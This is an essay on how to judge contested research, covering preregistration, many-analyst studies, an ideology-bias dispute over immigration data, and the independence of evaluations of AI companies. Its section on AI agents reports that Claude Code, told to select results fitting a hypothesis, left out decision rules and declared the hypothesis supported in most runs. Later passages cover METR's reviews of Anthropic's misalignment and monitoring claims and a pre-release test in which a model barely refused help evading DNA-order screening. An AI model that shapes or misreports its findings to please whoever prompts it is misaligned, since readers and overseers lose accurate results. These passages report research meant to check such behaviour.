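There is little evidence that journals find preregistered work dull. In the comparison by van den Akker and colleagues, preregistered studies took about as long to get through review as other studies (258 days against 269) and collected slightly more citations. The comparison leaves out studies that were never published, and careful researchers may write better papers whether or not they preregister.

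Preregistration was hoped to make researchers less inclined to feel that they knew the answer all along, since writing down predictions should keep them honest about what they expected. This benefit has not appeared so far. Rubin, in a newsletter on research methods, quotes a 2026 study by Blank and colleagues that looked for it among scientists presenting posters and found no support for it. Blank and colleagues add that hindsight bias may be less common than psychologists had assumed.

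The hardest objection to answer is that requiring plans could make them worthless. Plans take time to write, which is hardest for junior researchers and those with few assistants. Researchers who write one only because a journal requires it may keep it as vague as the rules allow. Since January 2018, the American Economic Association's journals have required researchers to register field experiments, yet only 35% of the results from randomised trials in those journals came from studies registered before the trial ended. Brodeur and colleagues warn that the link between plans and cleaner results might not hold if plans became compulsory. A funder of politically charged AI research could reduce this risk by paying someone, preferably someone who expects the opposite result, to compare the plan with the finished article and publish a list of the differences.

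## What happens when many teams analyse the same data

A plan written in advance shows that researchers didn't pick their analysis because they liked its result, but not that another careful team would have planned the same analysis or reached the same answer. A skeptic can therefore accept that nobody cheated and still suspect that the finding depends on who did the work. Organisers of a many-analyst study test this by giving many teams the same data and question to work on separately.

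### How to run a many-analyst study

In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) asked many teams to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies such as pensions and unemployment benefits. They recruited through academic networks and social media, and 161 researchers in 73 teams finished the task. Everyone who finished became a co-author whatever they found, so a striking result earned no extra reward.

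Before analysing anything, participants filled in a questionnaire about their expertise, their views on immigration policy and whether they expected the hypothesis to be true. Each team then reproduced a published analysis to get to know the data, designed what it considered the best test, and submitted its plan before running it. The organisers checked every team's code, and some results changed when they found mistakes.

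Participants also ranked the methods of four or five other teams from short descriptions, before seeing any other team's results, so dislike of a result couldn't affect the rankings.

The organisers also need a rule for combining the answers. Teams in the immigration study submitted between one and 124 statistical models each, so Breznau and colleagues weighted the results to make every team count equally. Other organisers might report the median estimate, or give more weight to teams whose methods their peers rated highly. Organisers should choose the rule before the results arrive, because dropping low-rated teams afterwards would give them another way to steer the answer.

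### Comparing disagreement with chance error

A standard error covers only chance error. When teams analyse the same sample differently, their estimates also vary because of their choices, which some economists call nonstandard error. Organisers can measure this variation as the standard deviation of the teams' estimates or as the interquartile range, the width of the middle half. The interquartile range is less sensitive to a few extreme results.

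Suppose, with invented numbers, that five teams analyse the same trial of a political chatbot. They estimate that it raised support for a candidate by 1.0, 1.7, 2.5, 3.3 and 4.0 percentage points. The average is 2.5 and the standard deviation between teams is 1.2. Each team reports a standard error of 0.9. A reader who sees only one team's paper, and has no idea whether that team is typical, faces both kinds of error. If they are independent, their squares add:

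√(0.9² + 1.2²) = 1.5.

Averaging the five teams shrinks the disagreement but leaves the chance error alone, because every team used the same participants:

√(0.9² + 1.2²/5) ≈ 1.05.

| Estimate of 2.5 points from | Standard error | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| One team, ignoring the others | 0.9 | 0.7 to 4.3 |
| One team, allowing for disagreement | 1.5 | −0.4 to 5.4 |
| The average of five teams | 1.05 | 0.4 to 4.6 |
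| The average of 100 teams | 0.91 | 0.7 to 4.3 |

A single team would call its 2.5-point effect statistically significant, but a reader who allows for what other teams might have found can't rule out an effect of zero. Recruiting 100 teams would remove nearly all the uncertainty that comes from differences between teams, but only more participants would reduce the remaining uncertainty.

The formula assumes that the teams are estimating the same quantity and that their choices don't all bias the estimates in the same direction. If most teams share a habit that inflates the effect, the average will be inflated too. A many-analyst study that recruits from one political camp could therefore produce a reassuringly narrow range of estimates around a wrong answer.

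### Multiverse analysis

A single team can also explore the alternatives with a multiverse analysis, in which it lists every choice it considers defensible and runs all the combinations. For example, three ways to measure the outcome, two exclusion rules and four sets of adjustments make 24 analyses. The 70 versions of the accuracy-prompt analysis, which rival researchers ran together, were a small multiverse. The method is inexpensive, and it works when researchers can't share confidential data.

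The weakness of a multiverse analysis is that somebody has to list the choices it will vary. Breznau and colleagues built a multiverse of 2,304 simulated models for their immigration question, and 23 analytical choices explained just over 16% of the variation in the models' results. The choices the organisers identified among the real teams explained only 2.6% of the variation in those teams' results. Real analysts evidently differ in many small ways that nobody thinks to list. A skeptic who distrusts a research team has just as much reason to distrust its list of defensible choices.

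### Red cards, brain scans and share prices

Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues published the first well-known many-analyst study in 2018. They asked 29 teams whether soccer referees give more red cards to players with dark skin than to players with light skin. Every team used a different statistical model. Their estimates of dark-skinned players' odds of getting a red card ranged from about 11% lower than light-skinned players' odds to almost three times as high, with a median of about 31% higher. Twenty of the 29 teams found a statistically significant difference.

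In 2020, Rotem Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues reported on 70 teams that had analysed the same brain scans of 108 people making gambles. Each team answered yes or no to nine hypotheses about which brain regions would respond. No two teams prepared the images in the same way, according to *The replication crisis has led to positive structural, procedural, and community changes*, a 2023 review. The teams came close to consensus on four hypotheses, with 84% saying yes to one and about 94% saying no to each of the other three. On the remaining five, between 21% and 37% said yes. The teams' maps of brain activity were more alike than their answers, so part of the disagreement came from converting graded maps into yes-or-no answers.

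Albert Menkveld and colleagues had 164 teams test six hypotheses about trading on a European exchange. The disagreement between teams was about as large as the standard errors they reported. It shrank after the teams received comments from peers and read the papers that reviewers had rated best. The teams also underestimated how much they would disagree, which suggests that an author who calls a result robust may not know how others would have analysed the data.

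### How often published findings survive

The organisers of these studies may have picked unusually messy questions. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (Aczel and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*, gives a better idea of what is typical because it covers a random sample of 100 studies published between 2009 and 2018. At least five people independently reanalysed one claim from each study, using the original data.

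Of the 504 reanalyses, 74% reached the same conclusion as the original authors, 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite. All the analysts agreed with the original conclusion on 34 of the 100 claims, and more than half agreed on 80.

Effect sizes were much less stable than their direction. Only 34% of the new estimates were within 0.05 standard deviations of the original, and 57% were within 0.20. The median effect fell from 0.43 standard deviations in the original papers to 0.35 in the reanalyses. Aczel and colleagues note that the original authors may have leaned towards large effects, the reanalysts may have leaned towards small ones, or both.

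Reanalysts who rated themselves as statistical experts disagreed with the original papers about as often as the others did. The type of study made more difference, with reanalysts reaching the original conclusion 82% of the time for experiments and 69% for observational studies. So a researcher with money for one many-analyst study on AI would probably learn more by having the teams analyse a model's answers to political questions than data from a randomised trial of persuasion.

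These results could understate the problem, because Aczel and colleagues left out studies whose data they couldn't get or whose published numbers they couldn't reproduce. The reanalysts had also read the original papers, which may have made them more likely to use the same methods, although some may have wanted to find something new. Five analysts per claim is also too few to show the full range of reasonable answers.

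Aczel and colleagues think preregistration would make original findings less inflated but would hardly reduce the disagreement between analysts. Preregistration commits a team to one way of analysing the data without making that way better than the others.

### Did the teams answer the same question?

The most persistent criticism is that much of the disagreement comes from vague questions. In 2021 the sociologists Katrin Auspurg and Josef Brüderl reanalysed the red-card data and argued that the teams had read the question in different ways. Some had asked whether dark-skinned players get more red cards, which can be answered by counting. Others had asked whether a referee would treat the same player differently if his skin were lighter. Only the second question gives a team reason to adjust for a player's position, since defenders commit more fouls. When Auspurg and Brüderl settled on one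 precise question, the results fell within a narrow range.

The same problem has arisen in epidemiology. *Marital status and risk of cardiovascular disease*, a many-analyst project, found that its analysts had pursued different estimands. Estimands can differ in the effect being studied, such as getting married or years of married life, and in the population, such as everyone who could marry or only people who don't yet have heart disease. In a commentary on the project, *What can be learned when multiple analysts arrive at different estimates*, Rohrer, Davey Smith and Munafò (2025) repeat the criticism of the red-card study. *One data set, many analysts* (2023) advises researchers to write down both the broad question and the formal statistical question they will use to address it, because people who agree on the first can still disagree about the second.

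*A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight* (Engzell, 2023) made a similar objection to the immigration study. The teams could choose from two main measures of immigration and six policies, including jobs, pensions and housing. Immigration might reduce support for one policy and leave support for another unchanged, so two teams with different answers could both be right.

Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, agreed that researchers should specify their questions carefully. But they had set out to reproduce a common situation in social science, where a researcher has a general hypothesis and a dataset that seems suitable for testing it. They were not trying to find the best test of the hypothesis. They added that nobody yet knew how much a more precise question would reduce the disagreement.

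This is a good defence of the study as a description of how social scientists work, but it doesn't answer the charge that organisers could have prevented much of the spread. Later studies give some evidence on that charge. In *The Sources of Researcher Variation in Economics* (2025), Huntington-Klein, Pörtner and colleagues had 146 teams estimate the effect of an American immigration policy on employment three times, with less freedom each time.

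| Round | What the organisers fixed | Interquartile range of the estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The question and the data source | 3.1 percentage points |
| 2 | Also the research design | 4.0 percentage points |
| 3 | Also the cleaning of the data | 2.4 percentage points |

Giving the teams cleaned data brought their results closer together, but prescribing the design didn't, largely because some teams didn't follow it properly. Published articles seldom give much space to decisions about who counts as eligible or what to do with missing answers, yet these decisions seem to matter at least as much as the choice of statistical method.

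In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026), researchers gave AI systems the same dataset, hypothesis and fixed estimand. Independent runs still estimated widely different effects and often reached opposite conclusions about the hypothesis. AI systems may not disagree for the same reasons as people, but this result and the economics study both suggest that a precise question is necessary for consistent results but not sufficient.

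If the organisers of a politically charged study clean the data themselves, the teams will agree more, but a skeptic can say that the organisers made the important decisions before the teams started. They could instead have one person from each camp clean the data separately and then give every team both versions.

### Seventy-one teams on immigration

Of the 73 teams in the immigration study, 71 produced numerical results, from 1,253 models. Slightly more than half of the estimates were not significantly different from zero. About a quarter suggested that immigration reduces support for social policies, and 16.9% suggested that it increases support. Some teams drew separate conclusions for the number of immigrants already in a country and for the rate of new arrivals, so there were 89 conclusions in all. Teams rejected the hypothesis in 54 of them, supported it in 23 and called it untestable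 with these data in 12.

Breznau and colleagues then tried to explain the differences by cataloguing 107 common analytical decisions and looking at the teams' expertise and beliefs, but more than 95% of the variation in the estimates remained unexplained. The teams' views on immigration were not significantly related to their results. The teams' estimates explained only about a third of the variation in their conclusions, so teams with similar estimates often interpreted them differently.

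Maya Mathur and colleagues pointed out that most of the estimated effects were small in either direction. In *Reply to Mathur et al*, the organisers conceded that they should have paid more attention to effect sizes. A reader could fairly summarise the study as showing that immigration has little effect on support for social policies in these data, and that researchers disagree about whether the effect is positive or negative.

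### Did researchers' politics shape their results?

In January 2026, *Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (Borjas and Breznau, 2026) reported that researchers' views did matter, contrary to the 2022 finding from the same data. George Borjas is a Harvard economist who studies immigration, and Nate Breznau led the original project. They sorted the teams by members' answers on whether immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed, and counted 31 teams as pro-immigration, 31 as moderate and nine as anti-immigration.

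In the raw data, the average estimate was 0.014 for pro-immigration teams, −0.008 for moderate teams and −0.019 for anti-immigration teams, where a negative number means immigration reduces support for social policies. The gap between pro- and anti-immigration teams was therefore 0.033. After Borjas and Breznau adjusted for team size, skills, experience and academic discipline, it grew to 0.085 (p = 0.008), about two-thirds of the distance between the 10th and 90th percentiles of all estimates.

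Most of the gap came from combinations of five decisions, such as whether to merge the six policy questions into one score and which countries to include. Only anti-immigration teams used the combinations that tended to give the most negative results, and only pro-immigration teams used those that tended to give the most positive. Other participants, who ranked the methods without seeing the results, preferred the moderate teams' methods to those of either extreme.

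Borjas and Breznau explained that the 2022 analysis had missed this because it adjusted for the teams' analytical choices. If politics affects results by affecting those choices, adjusting for them removes the effect the analysis was meant to detect. Someone who compared smokers and non-smokers with equally damaged lungs would likewise underestimate the harm of smoking. The logic is sound, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the 2022 article also compared the teams' views with their average results without adjusting for their choices, and found no significant relation.

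Borjas and Breznau also wrote about the result in *City Journal*, a magazine published by a conservative think tank, and said it helped explain some of the public's skepticism toward scientists.

Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, reproduced the published numbers but found that they depended on how Borjas and Breznau had coded academic disciplines. Adjusting for discipline in effect compares teams only with others in the same disciplinary category. Four teams were alone in their categories, so they had no influence on the estimate. Their 80 results contradicted the claim of ideological bias. When Auspurg and Brüderl included these teams, the link between politics and results was no longer statistically significant. It also lost significance when they measured and weighted the results as the 2022 article had.

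Their comment also raises a more general doubt. *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, a newsletter post that quotes the comment at length, explains that the link is close to zero until one adjusts for discipline. Such patterns are rare, and they often mean that the model is wrong unless there is a good reason to expect one. Borjas and Breznau had argued that a fair comparison has to adjust for discipline because disciplines differ in both politics and methods. That is a reason to adjust, but it doesn't explain why disciplines should hide a real effect.

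Borjas and Breznau (2026) responded in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, calling the charge of a coding error "simply false" and saying that nothing in the comment warranted a correction. They pointed out that their article had acknowledged its small sample and other limits. *Science Advances*, which published the article, appears to have taken no public action by early December 2026.

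Whether the finding holds under a reasonable change in the coding matters more than whether "error" is the right word. Even a deliberate grouping would be a weak basis for a claim about researchers' politics if it left four teams without a comparison.

Each side ran a multiverse, and the results were almost opposite. Borjas and Breznau reported 883 versions of their analysis, and the effect of ideology was significant at the 10% level in 88% of them. Auspurg and Brüderl estimated 84 models and found a significant effect in only three, the original preferred analysis and two close variants. Each multiverse mostly supported the view of the people who designed it. A list of models that both sides had agreed on before running any of them would have been far more informative.

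The quarrel also became personal. In an earlier version of the response, dated June 2026, Breznau and Borjas noted that Auspurg and Brüderl had rechecked more than ten studies and found every one fragile, and suggested that these critics might themselves be biased. The abstract of the later version leaves this out. A commenter on a blog post by Andrew Gelman cited what he called Borjas's "long history of dodgy anti immigration research". Neither complaint helps determine whether four teams belong in the comparison.

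In his post *The new rule in economics*, Gelman mocked how Borjas and Breznau labelled statistical significance. They had starred results with p below 0.10 in their article and used a threshold of 0.20 in a table in their response. Several commenters replied that a star for 0.10 is normal in economics, but nobody defended 0.20. Gelman would have preferred Borjas and Breznau to say openly that their data were noisy.

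Borjas and Breznau called their evidence exploratory and pointed out that nobody had assigned the researchers' views at random. "Exploratory" seems right. Only nine teams counted as anti-immigration, usually because a single member wanted much tougher laws, so the data can't show convincingly that researchers' politics shaped their results. The data also can't show that politics had no influence, though the newsletter post suggests that they come close.

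It is unclear which result a partisan would want. A commenter on the newsletter post observed that some libertarians favour immigration because they hope it will weaken support for the welfare state. The researchers' policy views were also almost unrelated to the results they expected (correlation −0.08; Borjas and Breznau, 2026, *Supplementary Materials for Ideological bias in the production of research findings*). A better test would use a question on which the two camps clearly want different answers, and would recruit enough people from each. Nobody who answered the immigration study's open call chose the most restrictive answer on its seven-point scale.

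### AI agents as the analysts

Recruiting 70 teams takes a long time, but an AI agent (a system that can write and run its own code) can repeat an analysis many times at little cost. In 2025, though, such agents still did this work poorly when left alone. *Comparing Human-Only, AI-Assisted, and AI-Led Teams on Assessing Research Reproducibility* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2025) found that AI-led teams were 25 percentage points less likely than human teams to propose good robustness checks.

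Newer agents can produce many alternative estimates. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) gave the immigration task to Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex 20 times each. Claude Code produced 1,058 estimates, roughly three times as many as Codex or a random sample of 20 human teams. Most of the agents' estimates, like most of the humans', were not significantly different from zero.

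Alizadeh and colleagues then tried to bias the agents. In one condition, they told each agent that it was a social scientist who believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policies and wanted tougher immigration laws. The agents changed some of their methods, but their average estimates barely moved. The researchers contrast this with biased human analysts, but the difference they report among humans is small. About 28% of the estimates from the most anti-immigration third of teams were significantly negative, compared with 25% from the middle third. The contrast also relies on the disputed work by Borjas and Breznau.

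In another condition, the agents had instructions to try several defensible approaches and select the results that best fitted the hypothesis. Claude Code's estimates changed little, but the number of its runs that declared the hypothesis supported rose from two out of 20 to 18. For Codex, the number rose from three to five. Claude Code achieved its increase mostly by leaving out of its plans any rule for what would count as support. Twelve of its 20 plans had no such rule, and at least ten of those runs declared the hypothesis supported. Organisers who use AI analysts should therefore write the decision rule themselves and apply it to the estimates instead of relying on the agent's summary.

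Other researchers have found agents easier to sway. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), agents instructed to hold opposing beliefs often reached opposing conclusions from the same data, in fields including political science and public health. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, changing the agent's assigned persona or the underlying model shifted the results, even among analyses that an automated judge had approved. These experiments used different data and prompts, so they don't contradict the finding that one persona had little effect on the immigration estimates. Anyone who publishes an analysis by AI agents should also publish the full prompts, so that readers can check whether they steered the agents toward a conclusion.

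AI agents that run on the same model tend to make similar analytical choices. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) describes 150 agents that tested hypotheses on data from the New York Stock Exchange. To measure market efficiency, all 50 agents running one Anthropic model, Opus, chose one type of statistic, while 87 of the 100 running another, Sonnet, chose a different type. Some methods that human researchers had used never appeared. The 150 agents therefore provide far fewer than 150 independent opinions, so the averaging formula, which treats the teams' choices as independent, would make their combined answer look too certain.

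In the same experiment, a single choice explained much of the disagreement about each hypothesis, up to 95% in one case. Agents that measured trading volume in dollars found it rising by 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares found it falling by 4.6%. Both can be true if share prices rose, so the agents were answering different questions. A team planning a study could make more modest use of agents by running them on trial data to find choices like this one, then having the opposing camps settle those choices before any human analyst starts work.

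## Independence from companies and funders with a stake in the result

In AI research, the company under study often supplies the model, the data or the money, so a skeptic can doubt a study's result even after finding no fault with its design. If the company left something out of the data, seventy teams can analyse it carefully and all reach the same wrong answer. A preregistered plan doesn't prevent this, since it covers only what researchers do with the data they receive.

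### How much readers discount a funder

Medicine has had this problem with drug companies for decades. In *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (2012), Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues sent American internists summaries of invented trials of three invented drugs, and 269 doctors replied. The trials varied in rigour. For the same trial, the researchers randomly varied whether the summary said that a drug company had paid, said that the National Institutes of Health (the US government's medical research agency) had paid, or didn't mention funding.

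The doctors' odds of being willing to prescribe a drug were about three times as high after a rigorous trial as after a middling one. But for identical trials, the odds were only about half as high when a company had paid as when the government had. Doctors who read that a company had paid also rated the methods as less rigorous than doctors who read nothing about funding. The effect of company funding was similar for good and bad trials. If the two effects multiply, the odds would still be about 1.6 times as high for a rigorous company-funded trial as for a middling government-funded one, so a company with a bad reputation gains by improving its methods.

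It is reasonable to discount research somewhat when its funder has a stake in the result. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) found that company-sponsored studies of drugs and devices reported favourable results about 27% more often than other studies. Standard checks of the methods didn't explain the difference. For example, a company can compare its drug with a weak rival in an otherwise impeccable trial, and checks of randomisation and blinding won't reveal the problem.

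Funders who believe that AI is dangerous invite the same doubt. An institute founded to prevent AI disasters would find it harder to raise money if AI turned out to be safe, and its staff have often spent years arguing that it isn't. Open Philanthropy, for example, paid for the two-month debate about AI risk and helped choose the participants on the concerned side. Someone who distrusts a company's own measure of its model's political slant should also ask who paid for a trial of AI and dangerous biology.

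A funder's interest matters most when a study reports the result the funder wanted, because a study steered by its funder would seldom report the opposite. A company's finding that its own product does harm should therefore persuade a skeptic more than its finding that the product is safe. Similarly, an institute that expects danger should be more persuasive when its findings are reassuring.

### The choices that decide independence

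Readers usually ask first who paid, but a company can pay for a study it doesn't control, or control a study it doesn't pay for. Five choices matter:

- Who picks the question? A company that can't alter an answer may still be able to refuse a study that might embarrass it.
- Who holds the data? Researchers who see only what company staff send them can't tell what is missing.
- Who can delay or redact the report? A delay of a year can make a finding about an AI model useless.
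- Who pays, and in what form? Access to a model that nobody else can study is worth a lot to a researcher, and a company can withdraw it.
- Who may reanalyse the results? If only friendly researchers can, their agreement won't reassure anyone else.

### Facebook and the 2020 election

The most closely watched arrangement of this kind began in early 2020, when Meta agreed to work with outside academics on how its platforms Facebook and Instagram affected that year's US presidential election. The founders of Social Science One, a body that arranges research partnerships between companies and universities, recommended Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker to lead the academics. Stroud and Tucker were responsible for forming the team of 17, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Annenberg Faculty and Alumni Lead Efforts To Understand How Facebook and Instagram*.

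Academics proposed the questions and designs for their studies with Meta, according to University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*. Meta could reject a design only if it was illegal, threatened users' privacy or wasn't feasible. The academics preregistered the studies. Meta could not censor findings, and the academic lead authors had the final say over the text. Meta paid for the research, but the academics, some of them longtime critics of the company, took no money from it.

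The first four papers appeared in *Science* and *Nature* in July 2023. Three reported experiments on users who had agreed to take part:

| What the researchers changed | What users saw | Effect on political attitudes |
|---|---|---|
| Showed posts in order of time instead of letting the algorithm choose | More political content and more from untrustworthy sources | No significant change in polarization |
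| Removed reshared posts from Facebook | Less political news | No significant change in polarization, but people knew less about the news |
| Cut posts from like-minded sources by about a third | More from sources on the other side, and less uncivil language | No measurable change on eight preregistered measures |

The fourth paper described what American users saw and found that liberals and conservatives got much of their political news from different sources.

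Preregistration makes it harder to claim that the academics set out to find nothing. Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* records that the team had predicted the time-ordered feed would reduce polarization on political issues. Later papers from the project were also mostly favorable to Meta. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* reported that removing political ads for six weeks had no detectable effect on knowledge, polarization or turnout. A paper published in July 2026 found that most users rarely saw content from untrustworthy sources and that removing it didn't measurably change their beliefs. In UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026), an outside researcher warned that technology companies might use the paper to exonerate themselves.

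These experiments can't show what years of Facebook had already done to its users, or what would happen if everyone's feed changed at once.

### The observer's verdict

The project also had an observer, Michael Wagner, a professor of journalism at the University of Wisconsin-Madison. He sat through more than 500 hours of meetings and read emails, drafts and journal reviews. He also held 41 interviews with Meta's researchers and the academic team, and others with Meta employees, research funders and academic experts. In *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, Hendrix (2023) interviewed Wagner about his verdict in *Science* that the research was rigorous and trustworthy but that the project should not be a model for others. Wagner called the arrangement "independence by permission".

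Wagner thought researchers should not depend entirely on the company for funding and should have the raw data. The project met neither condition. The academics could check code and watch Meta's staff run it on a shared screen, but they never had individual users' data on their own computers. Meta also refused to let them invent new features and test whether those would reduce polarization, so they could only study whether existing alternatives to the feed helped.

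One team asked Meta for data on who follows whom, and Meta refused. After *Science* had accepted the paper, a Meta researcher remarked that the team could have used network data after all, since another team on the project had a different kind. Wagner couldn't tell whether Meta had held back or there had been a misunderstanding. Former employees told him that Meta's researchers answered questions truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything.

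In the other episode, Meta's researchers told Wagner that they expected the feed experiments to show the smallest effects, and they recommended finishing those papers first. The early headlines then suggested that Facebook wasn't to blame. But the academics had their own reasons to agree, because experiments are quicker to analyse and leading journals like them.

Wagner's account shows how little an outsider can prove even with extraordinary access. Appointing an observer was still useful, because without one the public would not know about either episode.

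The academics had no control over Meta's publicity. In *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023), Meta said that the outside researchers had full independence. Nick Clegg, then its president of global affairs, wrote that the experiments added to evidence against the idea that Facebook's main features "alone" cause harmful polarization. Wagner replied that no serious person had claimed they did. *Science* also objected to Clegg's reading, and Stroud and Tucker had already stopped Meta from publishing it before the papers came out. Tech Policy Press' *The Politics of Social Media Research* calls the statement aggressive spin.

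### The emergency changes to the feed

In September 2024, Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues raised a more serious problem in a letter to *Science*. They argued that the experiment with the time-ordered feed had not accounted for emergency changes that Meta made to its algorithm around the election (Tech Policy Press, *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures*). Meta introduced 63 of these changes from about the start of November 2020 to make untrustworthy news less visible. University College Dublin, where one of the critics works, says users saw at least 24% less misinformation as a result. Meta went back to its earlier algorithm in March 2021.

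The control group used the normal Facebook feed, so the emergency changes altered the baseline for judging the time-ordered feed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that users of the time-ordered feed saw 100 untrustworthy posts for every 60 that the control group saw. If the emergency changes had cut the control group's figure by 24%, that group would have seen about 79 without them. Switching to the time-ordered feed would then have added about 21 posts in ordinary times, rather than the 40 measured in the experiment, so the results would make the ordinary algorithm look better at limiting misinformation than it was.

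In its defence, the original article defined the comparison as the feed Facebook was running during the study. Random assignment still worked, because both groups lived through the same election. The changes covered only part of the experiment, which had begun in late September. So the measurements can be right for those three months. But they don't support a judgement on Facebook's usual algorithm, which was what the public cared about. Nobody can tell from these data whether the time-ordered feed would have changed attitudes if the usual algorithm had been running.

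The problem here was with the quantity the study was estimating, which the company partly controlled. An agreement with an AI company should require a dated log of every change to the model, its hidden instructions and its filters during a study, and researchers should publish the log with the results. Researchers could also detect some changes the company forgot to report by asking the model test questions every day, as in the sample plan for a chatbot experiment.

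### Evaluators inside AI companies

AI companies have recently begun letting outsiders see much more than the academics saw at Meta. The main example is METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. In October 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that a METR team would have access much like an employee's. Anthropic explained that it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. It also said evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate.

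Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Its other evaluators get less access and more limited publishing rights. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors (METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire) in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI.

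| Arrangement | Can the company block publication? | What can it redact or delay? |
|---|---|---|
| METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report | Yes | Anything, though it redacted nothing |
| METR's embedded team at Anthropic | No | It can redact any non-public information |
| OpenAI's four assessors | No, they publish independently | It can redact confidential information and request delays |

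The table leaves out a weaker form of control, in which an assessor may be free to refuse a request for delay but reluctant to annoy a company whose permission it needs for the next study. METR doesn't accept payment for its assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, but it does accept access and free use of models. It has also tested models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen without company involvement, which was possible because anyone could download them. Such tests cover only the finished model, so they can't show how a company trains its models or what its staff have seen go wrong.

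Early access can have practical benefits. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, began testing OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026, three weeks before its release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early version that, with its external filters switched off, refused only 2.1% of requests for help in evading the safety screening of DNA orders. OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused all of them. SecureBio kept control of its methods and checked its work against AEF-1, a published standard for independent evaluations. But it had only four days to produce preliminary findings, and the summary became public two weeks after the release.

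### What METR could say and the public could not check

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend. The three METR researchers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, under older terms that let the company veto the review.

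METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk as of July 2026, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After reading examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, METR also concluded that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic allowed METR to publish that judgement, but outsiders can't check it because the examples remain private.

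METR's next assessment had more access but a bigger gap in the published evidence. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that staff equal to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and held about fifteen interviews. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models' abilities on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, though they wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or three times. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, which is much better than silent redaction. But METR also acknowledged that much of the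 hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust its choice among them.

Access did let METR correct the public record. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic put its central estimate just below two in the private version of the same document and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk was low but thought the July models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

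It isn't obvious which number Anthropic would have preferred. Its chief executive had cited the acceleration in calling for the industry to slow down, and a high figure supports that argument, but a figure above the company's own warning threshold would have been awkward. Believing whatever goes against a company's interest works poorly as a rule when the company has interests on both sides.

Some critics think METR is too close to Anthropic to check it. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any power METR has. He quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of those people. He suggests that METR would probably have to recuse itself under the standards for accountants. A different skeptic could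 complain that METR has a reason to find danger because it exists due to its founders' worries about AI. A reader who holds only one of these suspicions won't be reassured by the fact that others suspect the opposite bias.

METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report and found that the company had counted a missing survey answer as a "no" and that its evidence was inadequate for its conclusion. METR still agreed, on other evidence, that the risk was very low. In its two later reviews, it again criticised the case but accepted that the risk was low. This record doesn't settle whether METR is independent, because it could come from an honest evaluator looking at models that weren't yet very dangerous or from one willing to criticise anything except the conclusion that matters most to the company.

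Publishing the evidence would help readers tell the two apart. Cotra (2026), who works on METR's investigations, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that outsiders should have to trust evaluators not to lie, but not have to trust their judgement on hard scientific questions. Where secrecy is unavoidable, a company could let a second evaluator, chosen by its critics, see the same private material and write a separate conclusion. Agreement between two evaluators with opposite reputations would be more convincing than a longer report from either.

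### A checklist for readers

A study of a current AI model will rarely have a reassuring answer in every row. The unfavourable answers matter most when the result is what the funder or the data holder wanted.

| Question | Reassuring | Worrying |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the question? | Outsiders, including someone who expects an unwelcome answer | The company, or outsiders whose other proposals it refused |
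| Who holds the data? | The researchers have the raw data | Company staff run the analysis and pass on the results |
| Did the product change during the study? | The article includes a dated log of changes | Nobody outside the company could tell |
| Who can block, redact or delay? | Nobody, or the company within limits published beforehand | The company has a veto or can delay without a deadline |
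| Does the conclusion rest on hidden evidence? | The authors list what is missing and how much it matters | The authors don't say |
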